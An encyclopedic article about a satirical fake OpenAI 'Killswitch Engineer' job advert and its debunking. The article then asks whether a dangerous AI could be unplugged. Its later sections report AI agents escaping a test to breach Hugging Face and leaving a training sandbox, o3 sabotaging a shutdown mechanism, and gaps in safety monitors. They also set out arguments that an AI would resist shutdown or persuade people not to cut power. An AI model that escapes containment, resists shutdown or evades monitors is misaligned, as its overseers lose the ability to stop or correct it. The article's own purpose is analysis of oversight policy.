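# The fake OpenAI "Killswitch Engineer" job listing

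## What the listing said and how it was put together

The "Killswitch Engineer" listing is a fake job advert, written as a joke, in the name of OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. It spread on social media in 2023 as a screenshot. The advert offered $300,000 to $500,000 a year to stand next to the company's servers and unplug them if its AI turned on humanity. OpenAI had no such vacancy, and according to Kanaries' *Killswitch Engineer*, a debunking page on a software company's website, the job never appeared on OpenAI's careers page.

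A kill switch is any means of stopping a machine or program quickly in an emergency, such as a red button on a factory saw. For AI it is usually software, but in the listing it is an employee, preferably one who can throw a bucket of water on the servers.

The text suggests that the listing was satire, meant to be recognized as a joke, rather than a hoax. Someone trying to deceive job-seekers would surely have left out the line about the bucket. The maker is unknown, however, so the intention is a guess.

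### The text

*Killswitch engineer at OpenAI* (Gülen, 2023) contains the oldest copy of the text with a firm date. The article, published on the technology site Dataconomy on 11 September 2023, treated the job as real. The listing opens like an ordinary job advert, with the title, the location (San Francisco, California, United States) and the salary range.

The tone changes in the next paragraph, headed "About the Role", which begins, "Listen, we just need someone to stand by the servers all day". The recruit must unplug the servers "if this thing turns on us" and will get "extensive training" on a code word, which colleagues will shout if GPT "goes off the deep end and starts overthrowing countries". GPT is OpenAI's series of language models, which produce ChatGPT's answers.

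The listing gives three requirements under a second heading, "We expect you to". Applicants must be patient, know how to unplug things, and be excited about OpenAI's approach to research. They get bonus points if they can also throw a bucket of water on the servers.

Copies of the text differ slightly. In the screenshot, the bucket is part of the second requirement and is followed by "Just in case." Gülen's copy omits those three words and separates the whole list with commas, so the bucket looks like its own requirement. Kanaries' copy has the same omission, the same commas and the same stray capital letter in "The code word". Probably one of them copied the other, or both copied a third page, so their agreement is not independent evidence for the wording.

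### March 2023

Gülen dated the listing to March 2023. That date is uncertain (see below), but it was when readers would have most easily understood a joke about unplugging OpenAI's servers.

On 14 March OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model. *OpenAI releases GPT-4, a new version that 'surpasses ChatGPT'* (Capelouto, 2023) reported that the model could write code in all major programming languages, analyse images and read texts of up to 25,000 words, and that it outscored ChatGPT on tests such as the bar exam. The programmer Simon Willison quoted part of the company's announcement on his blog the same day (Willison, 2023). OpenAI claimed "human-level performance" for GPT-4 on various professional and academic tests, but said it was less capable than people in many real-world situations. The company had spent six months training the model to behave as intended, and described the results,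 including how well the model refused to go outside its guardrails, as its best ever but "far from perfect".

Two weeks later, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on all AI labs to immediately pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. It said the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly. The labs and independent experts should use the time to develop shared safety protocols. Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people had signed by 29 March. The signatories included Elon Musk, Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak, and the heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture.

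Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of internet humour, records jokes about the letter from 28 March, the day it began to spread on Twitter. That day, one user reposted a grotesque AI-made video of the actor Will Smith eating spaghetti as an argument for the pause. The next day, another posted a picture of Musk chasing ChatGPT, which drew roughly 2,400 likes in two days. The listing makes the same sort of joke about the same worry, so a date in or soon after March 2023 is plausible. But the resemblance is weak evidence, and people kept joking about dangerous AI long after that.

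### The real advert underneath

The listing looks official because much of its wording probably comes from a real OpenAI advert. OpenAI has advertised for years for a general "Research Engineer" in San Francisco, and the fake matches the wording of that advert at several points. The best copy to compare it with is OpenAI's *Research Engineer* (2023), which a science job board posted on 24 May 2023, because it dates from the same year as the fake and includes a salary.

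| Part | The listing | The Research Engineer advert, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly pay | $300,000–$500,000 | $200,000–$370,000, plus equity |
| "About the Role" | Stand by the servers and unplug them if necessary | Build AI systems and write machine learning code without bugs |
| "We expect you to", first item | Be patient | Have strong programming skills |
| Second item | Know how to unplug things | Have experience with large distributed systems (many computers working as one) |
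| Third item | Be excited about OpenAI's approach to research | The same, word for word |
| Optional extra | A bucket of water on the servers | Thoughtfulness about AI's effects; experience with fast deep learning code |

The third item is the kind of bland, standard wording that a company reuses from one advert to the next, and nobody would think it up for a joke. It appears word for word in a real OpenAI advert, under the same heading and also in last place. By far the most likely explanation is that somebody started from that advert, rewrote the paragraph and the first two requirements, and left the third alone. The bucket also has a counterpart, because the real advert follows its requirements with a short list of things that are "nice to have".

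This is still an inference, because no draft survives and nobody has come forward to describe making the picture. But the dated copies do show that the joker could have seen the real wording in time. A job board's copy of OpenAI's *Research Engineer* (2023), dated 11 January 2023, two months before GPT-4, already contains the three requirements. They also appear in a copy of OpenAI's *Research Engineer* (2025) from December 2025, and they were still unchanged in November 2026 in OpenAI's *Research Engineer* on the company's own site. The list stayed the same for nearly four years, so the comparison works for any date in 2023 that one might give the fake. The "About the Role" heading is missing from the January copy, where the job board used its own headings, so the earliest sighting of the full layout is from May 2023.

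OpenAI's *Research Scientist* is another possible source for the fake listing. It has the same two headings as the Research Engineer advert, and its list of three requirements ends with the same sentence about OpenAI's approach to research. The other two requirements are a track record of new ideas in machine learning and the ability to run one's own research agenda. A copy of OpenAI's *Research Scientist* (2023) is dated 13 January, so OpenAI was also recruiting for that job in early 2023. The word "Engineer" in the fake title is only weak evidence for the engineering advert, because a joker could have typed any title over the old one.

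Making such a picture takes a few minutes and no special skill. Anyone can use a web browser's developer tools to change the text of a page on their own screen, leaving the company's logo and typeface in place, and then take a screenshot. An image editor would also work. There is no record of which method the joker used.

### Why a joke advert has a salary

The salary of up to half a million dollars is part of the joke, but a San Francisco job advert from 2023 would also have a legal reason to show one. A California law of 2017 required employers to tell applicants the pay range for a job if they asked. DWT's *California Labor Commissioner Provides Clarification on New Pay Transparency Law* (2023) explains that Senate Bill 1162, which took effect on 1 January 2023, went much further. According to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *California Equal Pay Act and Pay Transparency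 Law*, an employer with 15 or more employees must put the pay range in every job posting, and a link to it is not enough. The range must be an honest estimate of what the employer expects to pay on hiring, and the state applies the rule to any job that could be done from California, even remotely.

OpenAI was well above the 15-employee threshold, so by March 2023 its San Francisco adverts had to include a salary range, and the copy from May does. The copy from 11 January has an empty salary field, either because OpenAI had not yet added the figure or because the job board failed to copy it. The joker therefore didn't need to invent the salary line and could have just changed the numbers. A fake San Francisco advert without one would have looked slightly odd to anyone job-hunting that spring.

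The salary in the fake listing was high but not absurd. Its range starts $100,000 higher and ends $130,000 higher than the real range from May 2023, the nearest available to the listing's supposed date. Real pay has since risen. The Research Engineer range was $295,000 to $440,000 in the December 2025 copy and $250,000 to $445,000 in November 2026. OpenAI has also offered more than the fake listing did. Fortune (2025) reported that in December 2025 the company was looking for a "head of preparedness" to reduce the harms of its technology, including harms to users' mental health and to cybersecurity, at $555,000 a year plus equity. Unlike the fake job, that is an executive post, paid for judgment.

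Much of the comedy lies in that mismatch. The layout, headings and pay are those of one of the most sought-after employers in technology, but a child could do the work. The "extensive" training covers one word, the alarm for the end of civilisation is a colleague shouting across the room, and the engineer pours the water when the plug is already out. The joker left the requirement to be excited about OpenAI's research unchanged, and it is funny because the person hired would be there to destroy that research. Kanaries also attributes the humour to timing, since people in 2023 were seriously asking whether anyone at a leading AI company could stop a model, a question to which the listing was a ridiculous answer.

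### Date and author

The listing existed by 11 September 2023, when Gülen's Dataconomy article reproduced it. This is the only firm date. Gülen also dates the listing to March 2023, but that claim is weaker because it came about six months later and without a link to an original post. Kanaries calls the listing a satirical post that circulated in mid-2023, but it also gives no link, and its page shows no publication date. Both accounts can be true if the picture first appeared in March and reached more people in the summer.

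The text of the listing gives little evidence of when it was written. It mentions "GPT" without a version number, so it could have been written before or after GPT-4. Gülen connected the job with GPT-5, which OpenAI did not release until August 2025, but the listing does not mention that version. The salary line is consistent with a date after 1 January 2023, when the California law took effect, though someone writing a joke listing could have included a salary in any year. Forum users also reposted the screenshot, but the surviving copies of their threads show only ages such as "2 years ago", which can be converted to dates only if it is known when the page was saved.

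The listing's author is unknown. Gülen mentions Twitter and Reddit as places where people discussed it, and Kanaries adds LinkedIn, but neither identifies the account that posted it first. Kanaries refers to an "original post" that was plainly a joke and says later users cropped the picture from it. That may well be right, since it would explain how the satire came to circulate without a label, but the post has not surfaced. Kanaries also notes that the picture returns whenever a new model makes headlines, so a copy from 2024 or later is a sign of recirculation and not evidence of the listing's origin. On present evidence, the listing was made by early September 2023, most likely in the spring or early summer of that year.

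## How the joke was taken as real and then debunked

The listing probably lost its label as a joke, as Kanaries suggests, when people on Twitter (now X), Reddit and LinkedIn shared the cropped picture without the post around it. The picture had an OpenAI logo, a city and a salary, like any other vacancy, and someone scrolling past might have missed the bucket of water. Without the original post or a dated early repost, the order of events before September 2023 is a reconstruction. There are also no figures for how many people saw the picture.

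Many readers got the joke. The screenshot also reached Lemmy, a Reddit-like network of independently run forums, where people played along. One claimed 30 years' experience of hanging around and unplugging things. Another had misread the title as "kills witch engineer" and thought that job sounded more exciting. Others discussed how the servers might fight back. They said the engineer would need very fast reflexes and the AI might fill the room with halon, a gas used to put out fires.

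One commenter asked, half seriously, what OpenAI could have connected the AI to that would let it kill anybody, and mentioned hospital drug pumps that are online while in use. But nobody in the surviving comments asks whether the vacancy is real or how to apply. Lemmy's users tend to be technically minded, so they were perhaps harder to fool than people on LinkedIn, where real job adverts appear in the same feed. No LinkedIn comments have turned up to test that guess.

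### The Dataconomy article

Gülen's article on Dataconomy, published on 11 September 2023, is the clearest case of someone presenting the listing as real. Gülen began by claiming that OpenAI "shook the tech world with a fascinating job posting". He had seen the memes and remarked on the advert's "humorous tone", but insisted that the job was serious and carried real responsibilities.

The listing asks the engineer to do little more than wait for a code word and pull the plug. Gülen added five more elaborate duties. The engineer would monitor the AI's performance for anomalies, deactivate a malfunctioning system "within milliseconds", judge the social and ethical impact of its behaviour in real time, understand its architecture in depth, and record every incident. Gülen also said the engineer would have to stop the system without corrupting data, whereas the listing mentions using a bucket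 of water.

None of these duties is in the listing, and Gülen gives no other source for them. The one about milliseconds is impossible for a person, who needs about a fifth of a second just to react to a signal. Software could act that fast, but then nobody would need to stand by the servers.

The rest of the article builds on the invented job. Gülen asks who should decide that an AI has become a threat, calls on OpenAI to explain how its "killswitch function" works, and wonders whether the role will lead universities to teach AI ethics. Some of these are good questions, but the advert is no evidence that OpenAI had created such a post or function. The article quotes nobody from OpenAI and does not say where Gülen found the advert. Gülen made the illustrations with Midjourney, an AI image generator. A copy of the page from December 2025, more than two years later, has no correction.

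The article doesn't make clear whether Gülen believed the screenshot or just covered it because it was popular. Either way, people could now cite an article on a technology site with a headline, a byline and a date, which a cropped picture lacks.

### Was there a GPT-5 to unplug?

Gülen also wrote that the engineer would oversee safety for OpenAI's "upcoming" GPT-5. This claim is easier to check than the rest because OpenAI CEO Sam Altman answered questions about GPT-5 several times that spring.

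On 13 April 2023, Altman spoke by video link at an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. When the interviewer asked about the open letter calling for a pause in AI training, he replied that an earlier version had wrongly claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5. "We are not, and won't for some time," he said, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Says There’s No Chat GPT-5 to Worry About…Yet*. He added that OpenAI was doing other things with GPT-4 that raised their own safety issues.

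The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023) reported Altman's statement to a US Senate hearing in May that OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 within the next six months. That period ran until November and included the day Gülen's article appeared. In June, Altman told an audience in India that the company was "nowhere close" to starting the training.

Altman had a motive to play down the next model, since critics were asking the company to stop. But the later record is consistent with his account. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) dates the model's release to 7 August 2025, almost two years after the article, so an engineer hired in March 2023 would have had no GPT‑5 to shut down.

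Like Gülen, the bank Morgan Stanley was premature about GPT-5. The Decoder noted that the bank had claimed in February, based on graphics card sales, that the model's training had already begun. The rumour was therefore circulating before the listing's supposed date, and it may be how GPT-5 got into the article.

### ChatGPT's answer

Somebody also asked ChatGPT what a killswitch engineer at OpenAI does and published the reply on a website as *Killswitch Engineer Roles and Responsibilities*. ChatGPT said it could not speak to the specific duties at OpenAI, then described the work in general terms, as though this were an established profession. It said the engineer designs the kill switch, builds it into the AI system's code, tests it, keeps it up to date and works with other teams. It called the role critical for safety and did not mention a joke.

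Language models often accept the premise of a question in this way because they produce a likely continuation of the text they are given, and a question about a job's duties is usually followed by a list of duties. The page has no date, but if the exchange took place in 2023, the listing was probably not in ChatGPT's training data, which for most of that year ended in September 2021.

The reply is more careful than Gülen's article because it makes no claim about OpenAI, but it would still have misled anyone trying to find out whether the job existed. Both texts start from the job title and describe what such a person would presumably do, so they look like two confirmations but contain no evidence.

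### How good is the debunking?

The plainest denial comes from Kanaries, which makes data analysis software. On its page, the company says the job is not real and suggests searching for real jobs instead, such as AI safety engineer.

The verdict is almost certainly right, but the page offers little proof, with no archived copy of the careers page and no statement from OpenAI. The current version recommends a guide to the best coding tools of 2026, so somebody wrote or revised it about three years after the joke. A company that sells software also has a commercial reason to answer a common search query, though this doesn't make the answer wrong.

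An archived list of OpenAI's vacancies from the spring of 2023 would be better evidence, but none has turned up. Copies of two captures by the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, do survive. *Join us in shaping the future of technology*, OpenAI's careers page as captured on 14 January 2023, has a heading for open positions but no list of them. The capture of 18 March, four days after the release of GPT-4, describes the company's values and benefits but also lists no jobs. Neither capture can confirm or refute the claim that the job never appeared there.

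This does not rule out that someone at OpenAI put the joke on the company's own site for a day. But there is no evidence of that, and reporters who were writing about OpenAI almost daily would probably have noticed.

No statement by OpenAI about the listing has come to light, nor has any article by a professional fact-checker. OpenAI's silence means little, since companies seldom deny jokes like this. The lack of a fact-check matters more, because a fact-checker might have found the author when the listing was new and easier to trace.

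This happened with another fake about OpenAI later the same year. After the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger died in November 2023, an image of a supposed news story linked him to a seat on OpenAI's board. The fact-checking site Snopes found that the story's heading picture, author and date matched those of Kissinger's real obituary. It then traced the image to a Twitter user who had posted it seven minutes after the time shown in the picture, and who confirmed making it. By then the image had more than 250,000 views. The fake was made in much the same way as the listing, whose maker probably rewrote a real OpenAI advert, but the Kissinger image has a known first post, time and view count, and an admission from its maker.

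### A fake that was easier to correct

In March 2023, the month in which Gülen places the listing, a made-up passage attributed to the pause letter also circulated on Twitter. Volunteers on the site could write corrections to misleading posts, which other volunteers then rated. In a note preserved in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2023), one volunteer explained that the passage was not in the letter. The volunteer couldn't say whether the fake was a joke or an attempt to frighten people, but linked to the real letter so readers could check.

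The note was up for rating by the early morning of 30 March, less than two days after the letter began to spread. Birdwatch Archive includes a rating from one volunteer who found the note helpful and praised its sources, and one from another who marked it as not helpful. Twitter shows a note to everyone only if enough people who usually disagree find it helpful, and there is no record of whether this one met that standard. The wording of the fake passage is also unknown.

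The letter attracted other pranks. A second note in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note* (2023) reported that the organisers had removed fake signatures in the names of Bill Gates, Sam Altman, the Chinese leader Xi Jinping and "Rahul Ligma", a name a prankster had used the year before to fool reporters outside Twitter's offices.

Anyone can expose an invented passage by searching the real letter, which is public, but the listing had no original to compare it with. Sceptics could only point out that the job was missing from OpenAI's site, which believers could explain by saying the company had filled the post or taken the advert down.

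### Checking a screenshot

Kanaries advises readers to treat a screenshot of a job advert as an unsourced claim and to check the employer's careers page. OpenAI's page, which recently listed 734 openings, can be searched by keyword. Finding the advert there would confirm that it is real, but not finding it is weaker evidence that it is fake, because employers delete adverts once they have filled the job.

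Searching for an unusual sentence from an older picture of a job advert, in quotation marks, can help show whether the advert was real. Job boards copy real adverts automatically and often keep them for years. One still has the Research Engineer advert that OpenAI published in January 2023. All the known copies of the Killswitch Engineer listing are screenshots or quotations in pages about it. A reverse image search, which looks for other copies of a picture, may also find an earlier version with the joke's original caption.

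Kanaries also suggests comparing the salary with the company's current pay. That would expose a clumsy fake, but the Killswitch Engineer listing gave a plausible salary, so reading the requirements to the end works better.

### A real job that sounds similar

In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, with higher pay than in the fake listing and an announcement nearly as dramatic. Rogelberg (2025) reported in *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary* that Altman wrote on X that it would be "a stressful job" and that the recruit would "jump into the deep end pretty much immediately". Altman hoped the person would help the company gain confidence in the safety of systems that can improve themselves. Gizmodo wrote that the position sounded "horrifying".

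This advert appeared more than two years after the listing, so it cannot explain why anybody believed the joke in 2023. But the screenshot keeps resurfacing, and people who see it now may well remember that OpenAI really did offer half a million dollars for a job about dangerous AI, which makes a killswitch engineer easier to believe.

The two jobs involve different work, and the real advert doesn't mention unplugging anything. According to OpenAI's *Head of Preparedness*, the person leads a small team that works out how a model could cause severe harm, tests whether it is able to, and designs safeguards, particularly against cyberattacks and biological threats. The test results must inform decisions about whether to launch a model, so most of this work happens before the public can use it, whereas the killswitch engineer acts only after GPT has started overthrowing countries. Candidates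 need deep technical expertise and must be comfortable making high-stakes judgments under uncertainty.

It is also much longer than the listing, and includes details of parental leave and background checks and a form for reporting adverts that break the law. A cropped screenshot would leave all that out, so its absence would not have made anyone suspicious.

OpenAI filled the post in February 2026 by hiring Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic, a rival AI company. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* reported that he spoke of "risks of extreme and even irrecoverable harm" and wrote that there was "a lot of work to do" and "not much time to do it".

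## Could someone simply unplug a dangerous AI?

For the plan in the listing to work, somebody has to notice that the AI has become dangerous, somebody has to decide to stop it, a colleague has to shout the code word, the engineer has to pull the plug, and the AI has to stop. Pulling the plug is the easiest of these steps. Most of the serious doubts are about whether people would decide to stop the AI and whether copies of it may still be running afterwards.

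### The case for the plug

An AI model is a program running on chips in a building. However capable it is, it stops when the chips lose power, so a company that controls every machine running it can shut it down. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall put the question to Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the American research institute RAND Corporation. Vermeer said that cutting the servers' power or network connection may be enough, and that a local cutoff is probably trivial to make: "You literally unplug a cable." He thought local measures could be enough for the kind of incident that has happened so far.

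The idea is nearly as old as the computer. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a BBC radio talk, the mathematician Alan Turing (1951) imagined machines that think better than people do. He said we might keep them in their place, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", but we would still feel humbled as a species. He mentioned the power switch only in passing and did not ask whether it would work. In another talk that year, quoted in Information Age's *Alan Turing’s nephew issues warning about artificial intelligence*, he expected the machines to take control "at some stage".

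Some powerful people still picture something close to the listing. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, President Trump said of troublesome robots, "We'll have a little gear. Boom." Microsoft cofounder Bill Gates takes a more careful view. Giella (2026) reported in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* that Gates said AI systems cannot yet seize computers by themselves and become impossible to shut down. Gates would rather governments require monitoring than a shutdown mechanism.

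The part about seizing computers is open to dispute. In July 2026, several of OpenAI's AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own using tools such as a browser, escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. But there are no reports that anyone was then unable to shut them down, so Gates still seems to be right on the main point.

A kill switch can also work without cutting the power. The software company Salesforce sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials an agent needs for its work, as an employer cancels a dismissed worker's keycard. Mark Nitzberg, who runs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that every chip in a data centre could require a fresh message from the authorities each minute and stop when none arrives. The AI would then stop unless somebody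 acted to keep it running, so a hesitant or absent engineer would do less harm than in the listing, where somebody has to act to stop it.

In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a related design in which chips work only with a valid licence. Versions of the technology exist, but the think tank said that engineers would have to harden them against tampering and that the countries with access to the best chips would have to coordinate. Nitzberg calls the AI kill switch "more of an aspiration than a reality".

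### Noticing

A person standing next to a server can tell very little about what the AI on it is doing. Signs of trouble appear in the text the model produces and the actions it takes, and there is far too much of both for people to review. Companies therefore use other AI models as monitors. OpenAI's monitor reads the notes a model writes while working through a task and alerts staff if the model seems to be doing something dangerous.

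Axios reported OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That would have been plenty of time to unplug the AI. But the company made the claim after the event, when it knew what to look for.

Anthropic reported weaker results for its own monitoring. It tested its monitor on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials. The monitor missed 20 of the attacks every time, caught eight every time, and caught the other twelve only some of the time. These figures are from a report on Claude Opus 4.6, which is no longer Anthropic's newest model, so the current system may do better. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

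### Deciding

Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, an essay from the same year as the listing, argues that even after a warning, people might not use a working off switch. A shutdown immediately hurts people who can complain, such as customers, employees and shareholders. Its benefit is preventing a disaster that nobody can later prove would have happened. If NASA had delayed the space shuttle Challenger's launch in January 1986 because of the cold, there would have been no explosion to show that the delay was right.

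Each postponement can also seem reasonable. In 2022, NASA left its Artemis I rocket on the launch pad as a storm approached, because moving it indoors would have disrupted the schedule. Managers kept seeing reasons for hope in the forecast until it was too late to move the rocket.

The essay's main example is OpenAI itself. In November 2023 the company's board fired Sam Altman and then, under pressure, took him back. Senior employees had been about to make millions from a share sale that reportedly valued the company at $86 billion, and his removal endangered the sale. A reader of the essay disagreed with its lesson, arguing that the board lost because it never gave a good reason, and that people would accept switching off an AI if there were a good reason to.

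That objection is fair, and firing a chief executive is only loosely comparable to stopping a machine. But the objection assumes that the evidence against the AI would be clear. Nitzberg expects that people may have to decide before they have all the information. Vermeer thinks a company has little incentive to use a kill switch, even one that is trivial to build, because stopping the AI costs money and helps competitors.

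The usual remedy is to decide as much as possible in advance. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School told Hall that companies without the right policies "have no prayer" of making a kill switch work. According to Axios, OpenAI now requires staff who receive an alert to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In principle, staff following this rule stop the activity when in doubt, whereas the engineer in the listing waits until colleagues are sure enough to shout.

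The essay proposes giving the shutdown decision to an independent body, probably part of the government. It bases this idea on the range safety officer at a rocket launch, who does not work for the people who want the rocket to fly and can destroy it if it goes off course. The essay also recommends clear criteria and regular rehearsals, but still calls shutdown an "extremely questionable safety plan".

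### What happened on 20 September 2026

An incident at OpenAI provides rare timings for the steps in the listing. On 20 September 2026, an agent reached the public internet from a training sandbox, a closed environment that should have contained it. The timings in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) come from the company's report.

| Step in the listing | At OpenAI | Time since the agent's first outside contact |
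|---|---|---|
| Somebody notices | The monitoring system raised an alert | About 12 minutes |
| The engineer hears the code word | A staff member acknowledged the alert | About 15 minutes |
| The AI stops | The automatic stop failed, and staff ended the run by hand | About 2 hours 40 minutes |

The alarm went off quickly, and someone answered it quickly. Roughly nine-tenths of the total time passed after that. The timings don't show whether staff spent it deciding what to do, trying to make the stop work, or wrongly believing the run had already ended. If the 30-minute rule was in force that day, they overran it by about two hours.

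Still, people did stop the agent. OpenAI then paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models and said it would not resume training this one. That must have been expensive, and it is not what one would expect from the essay's argument. But the model was still in training and had no customers to protest, so the incident is a poor guide to whether a company would switch off a product that millions of people use.

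In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* announced a system that the company says halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The 35 seconds do not include the time people take to decide.

### Which plug?

In the listing, one engineer stands by one set of servers. A popular AI model runs as many copies at once, in data centres in several countries. Their builders avoid single points of failure, so that a fire or power cut in one building does not interrupt the service. For the same reason, if an engineer unplugs the servers in one building, the system may send users' requests to another.

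Second Thoughts considered what it would take to shut down GPT-4 in late 2023. An engineer who found that the model had "gone rogue" would have to turn off ChatGPT, the separate services that other companies' software used to reach GPT-4, and the experimental copies inside OpenAI, which might not all be on a list. There could be dozens of systems. The engineer would also have to persuade Microsoft to turn off the copies it ran itself.

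Somebody also has to make sure the model stays off. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay from Twitter 16 hours after release, because users had taught it to produce offensive messages. A week later the company accidentally put it back online during a test. Tay was fairly harmless and Microsoft controlled it completely, so the mistake was only embarrassing.

The bucket of water would help even less. A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that people can copy and run on other machines. Water may ruin the chips running the model, but it won't affect a copy in another building. Once a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, nobody can recall every copy or switch the model off everywhere.

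Turing's nephew, Sir John Dermot Turing, makes an extreme version of this argument. He told Information Age that a system able to communicate with other computers and spread around the world would escape "in the instant that it is invented", and that pulling the plug would then be useless. This goes too far for today's large models, because a model can be online without having a working copy elsewhere. Running a copy takes a lot of specialised hardware, which somebody owns and pays for. Staff ended the 20 September agent's run after it had been on the internet for more than two and a half hours.

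But if a model did get copies of itself running on machines its developer could not find, local switches would no longer be enough. Vermeer called shutting down an AI worldwide "an almost impossible thing to do". He has explored using other AI agents to find and disrupt a rogue system, which is far more speculative than disconnecting a machine.

### Why an AI might resist

The discussion so far has assumed that the AI would not resist being unplugged. According to a well-known argument, a sufficiently capable AI would. Suppose a system pursues some goal and can predict the consequences of its actions. If people switch it off, it will probably not reach the goal. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell says of a robot sent for coffee, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Preventing the shutdown therefore improves the system's chances, whatever the goal is. A system that picks the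 actions most likely to succeed will tend to prevent the shutdown, even if nobody programmed it to fear death.

The conclusion holds only if the system knows about the switch, can do something about it, and gives the goal more weight than its training to obey people. Developers can work on all three conditions, for example by keeping the switch out of the system's reach or by training it to accept shutdown. Some models have interfered with shutdown mechanisms in experiments. The Blaze's *OpenAI sabotaged commands to prevent itself from being shut off* reported that OpenAI's o3 did so even though researchers at Palisade Research had told it to allow the shutdown.

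An AI could resist being unplugged without physically stopping anyone. Reynolds (2026), in *If A.I. starts to go off the rails*, asked several chatbots whether unplugging would work and had one of them, Claude, combine the answers. The chatbots agreed that no AI can keep electricity flowing through a cut wire, and that its most likely tactic would be to persuade people not to cut it. Chatbots are not an authority on what a future AI would do, but their answer makes sense. People already tend to delay, and an AI that could hide its actions or make the evidence look doubtful would give them another reason to wait.

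### Who should hold the switch?

The listing gives the kill switch to an employee of the company that makes the AI. In 2026 American politicians began to argue over whether AI companies should hold such switches themselves. Even some people in the industry wanted some kind of legal requirement, and in September Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark raised the idea of making kill switches mandatory.

The AI Kill Switch Act would give the federal government some control over AI shutdowns. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), companies would have to report serious incidents within 15 days and keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. The Department of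 Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials.

A company that defied an emergency order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and, if the operator offers them to others, earned at least $500 million in the previous year. A system earning $500 million a year brings in about $1.4 million a day, so ignoring the order would make no financial sense. Only a system earning more than roughly $7.3 billion a year would bring in more each day than the maximum penalty.

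The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which prompted it. It applies only to systems that companies offer to outsiders and to incidents outside structured testing, and the breach began in a test with an unreleased OpenAI model. The bill would probably not have covered the September incident either, because that model was still in training. The agent ran for less than three hours, so a department that learns of incidents up to 15 days later could not have stopped it. A government order is better suited to a danger that lasts for weeks while a company refuses to act.

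At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the new members take their seats in January 2027. Otherwise he will have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers and he belongs to the House leadership. But Trump said before the elections that he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost its majority.

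Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require any advanced model sold in the United States to have a kill switch controlled by the company. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and fellow Republican Rand Paul blocked it. *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (Express Tribune, 2026) reported that Paul worried such a broad rule would cover search engines and medical software. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into a program that checks prescriptions.

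Thresholds like those in Lieu's bill would largely address that worry. But Paul also objected to the haste and proposed that a bipartisan committee study the risks first. Kennedy rejected this as another delay. He told Fox News, in a report carried by WFMD as *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026), that Senate Republicans had "no appetite" for regulating AI. No later vote on Kennedy's bill has come to light.

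Without waiting for Congress, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September that tells state officials to advance a kill switch for the most powerful AI models and to check regularly that it works. The order revives part of a bill he vetoed two years earlier, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). It instructs state agencies and does not itself oblige any company to install a switch. *California AI Kill Switch Order Sets Nov 16 Deadline* (Mills, 2026) reported that the agencies had until 16 November to deliver their recommendations, but no published version has turned up.

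The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in mid-September, according to *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026). It is unclear whether the government has changed its position since then. The full headline continues "created in the US", which points to a difficulty for any country that hosts few of the machines. A British official with the legal right to unplug an AI would still need someone in America to do it.
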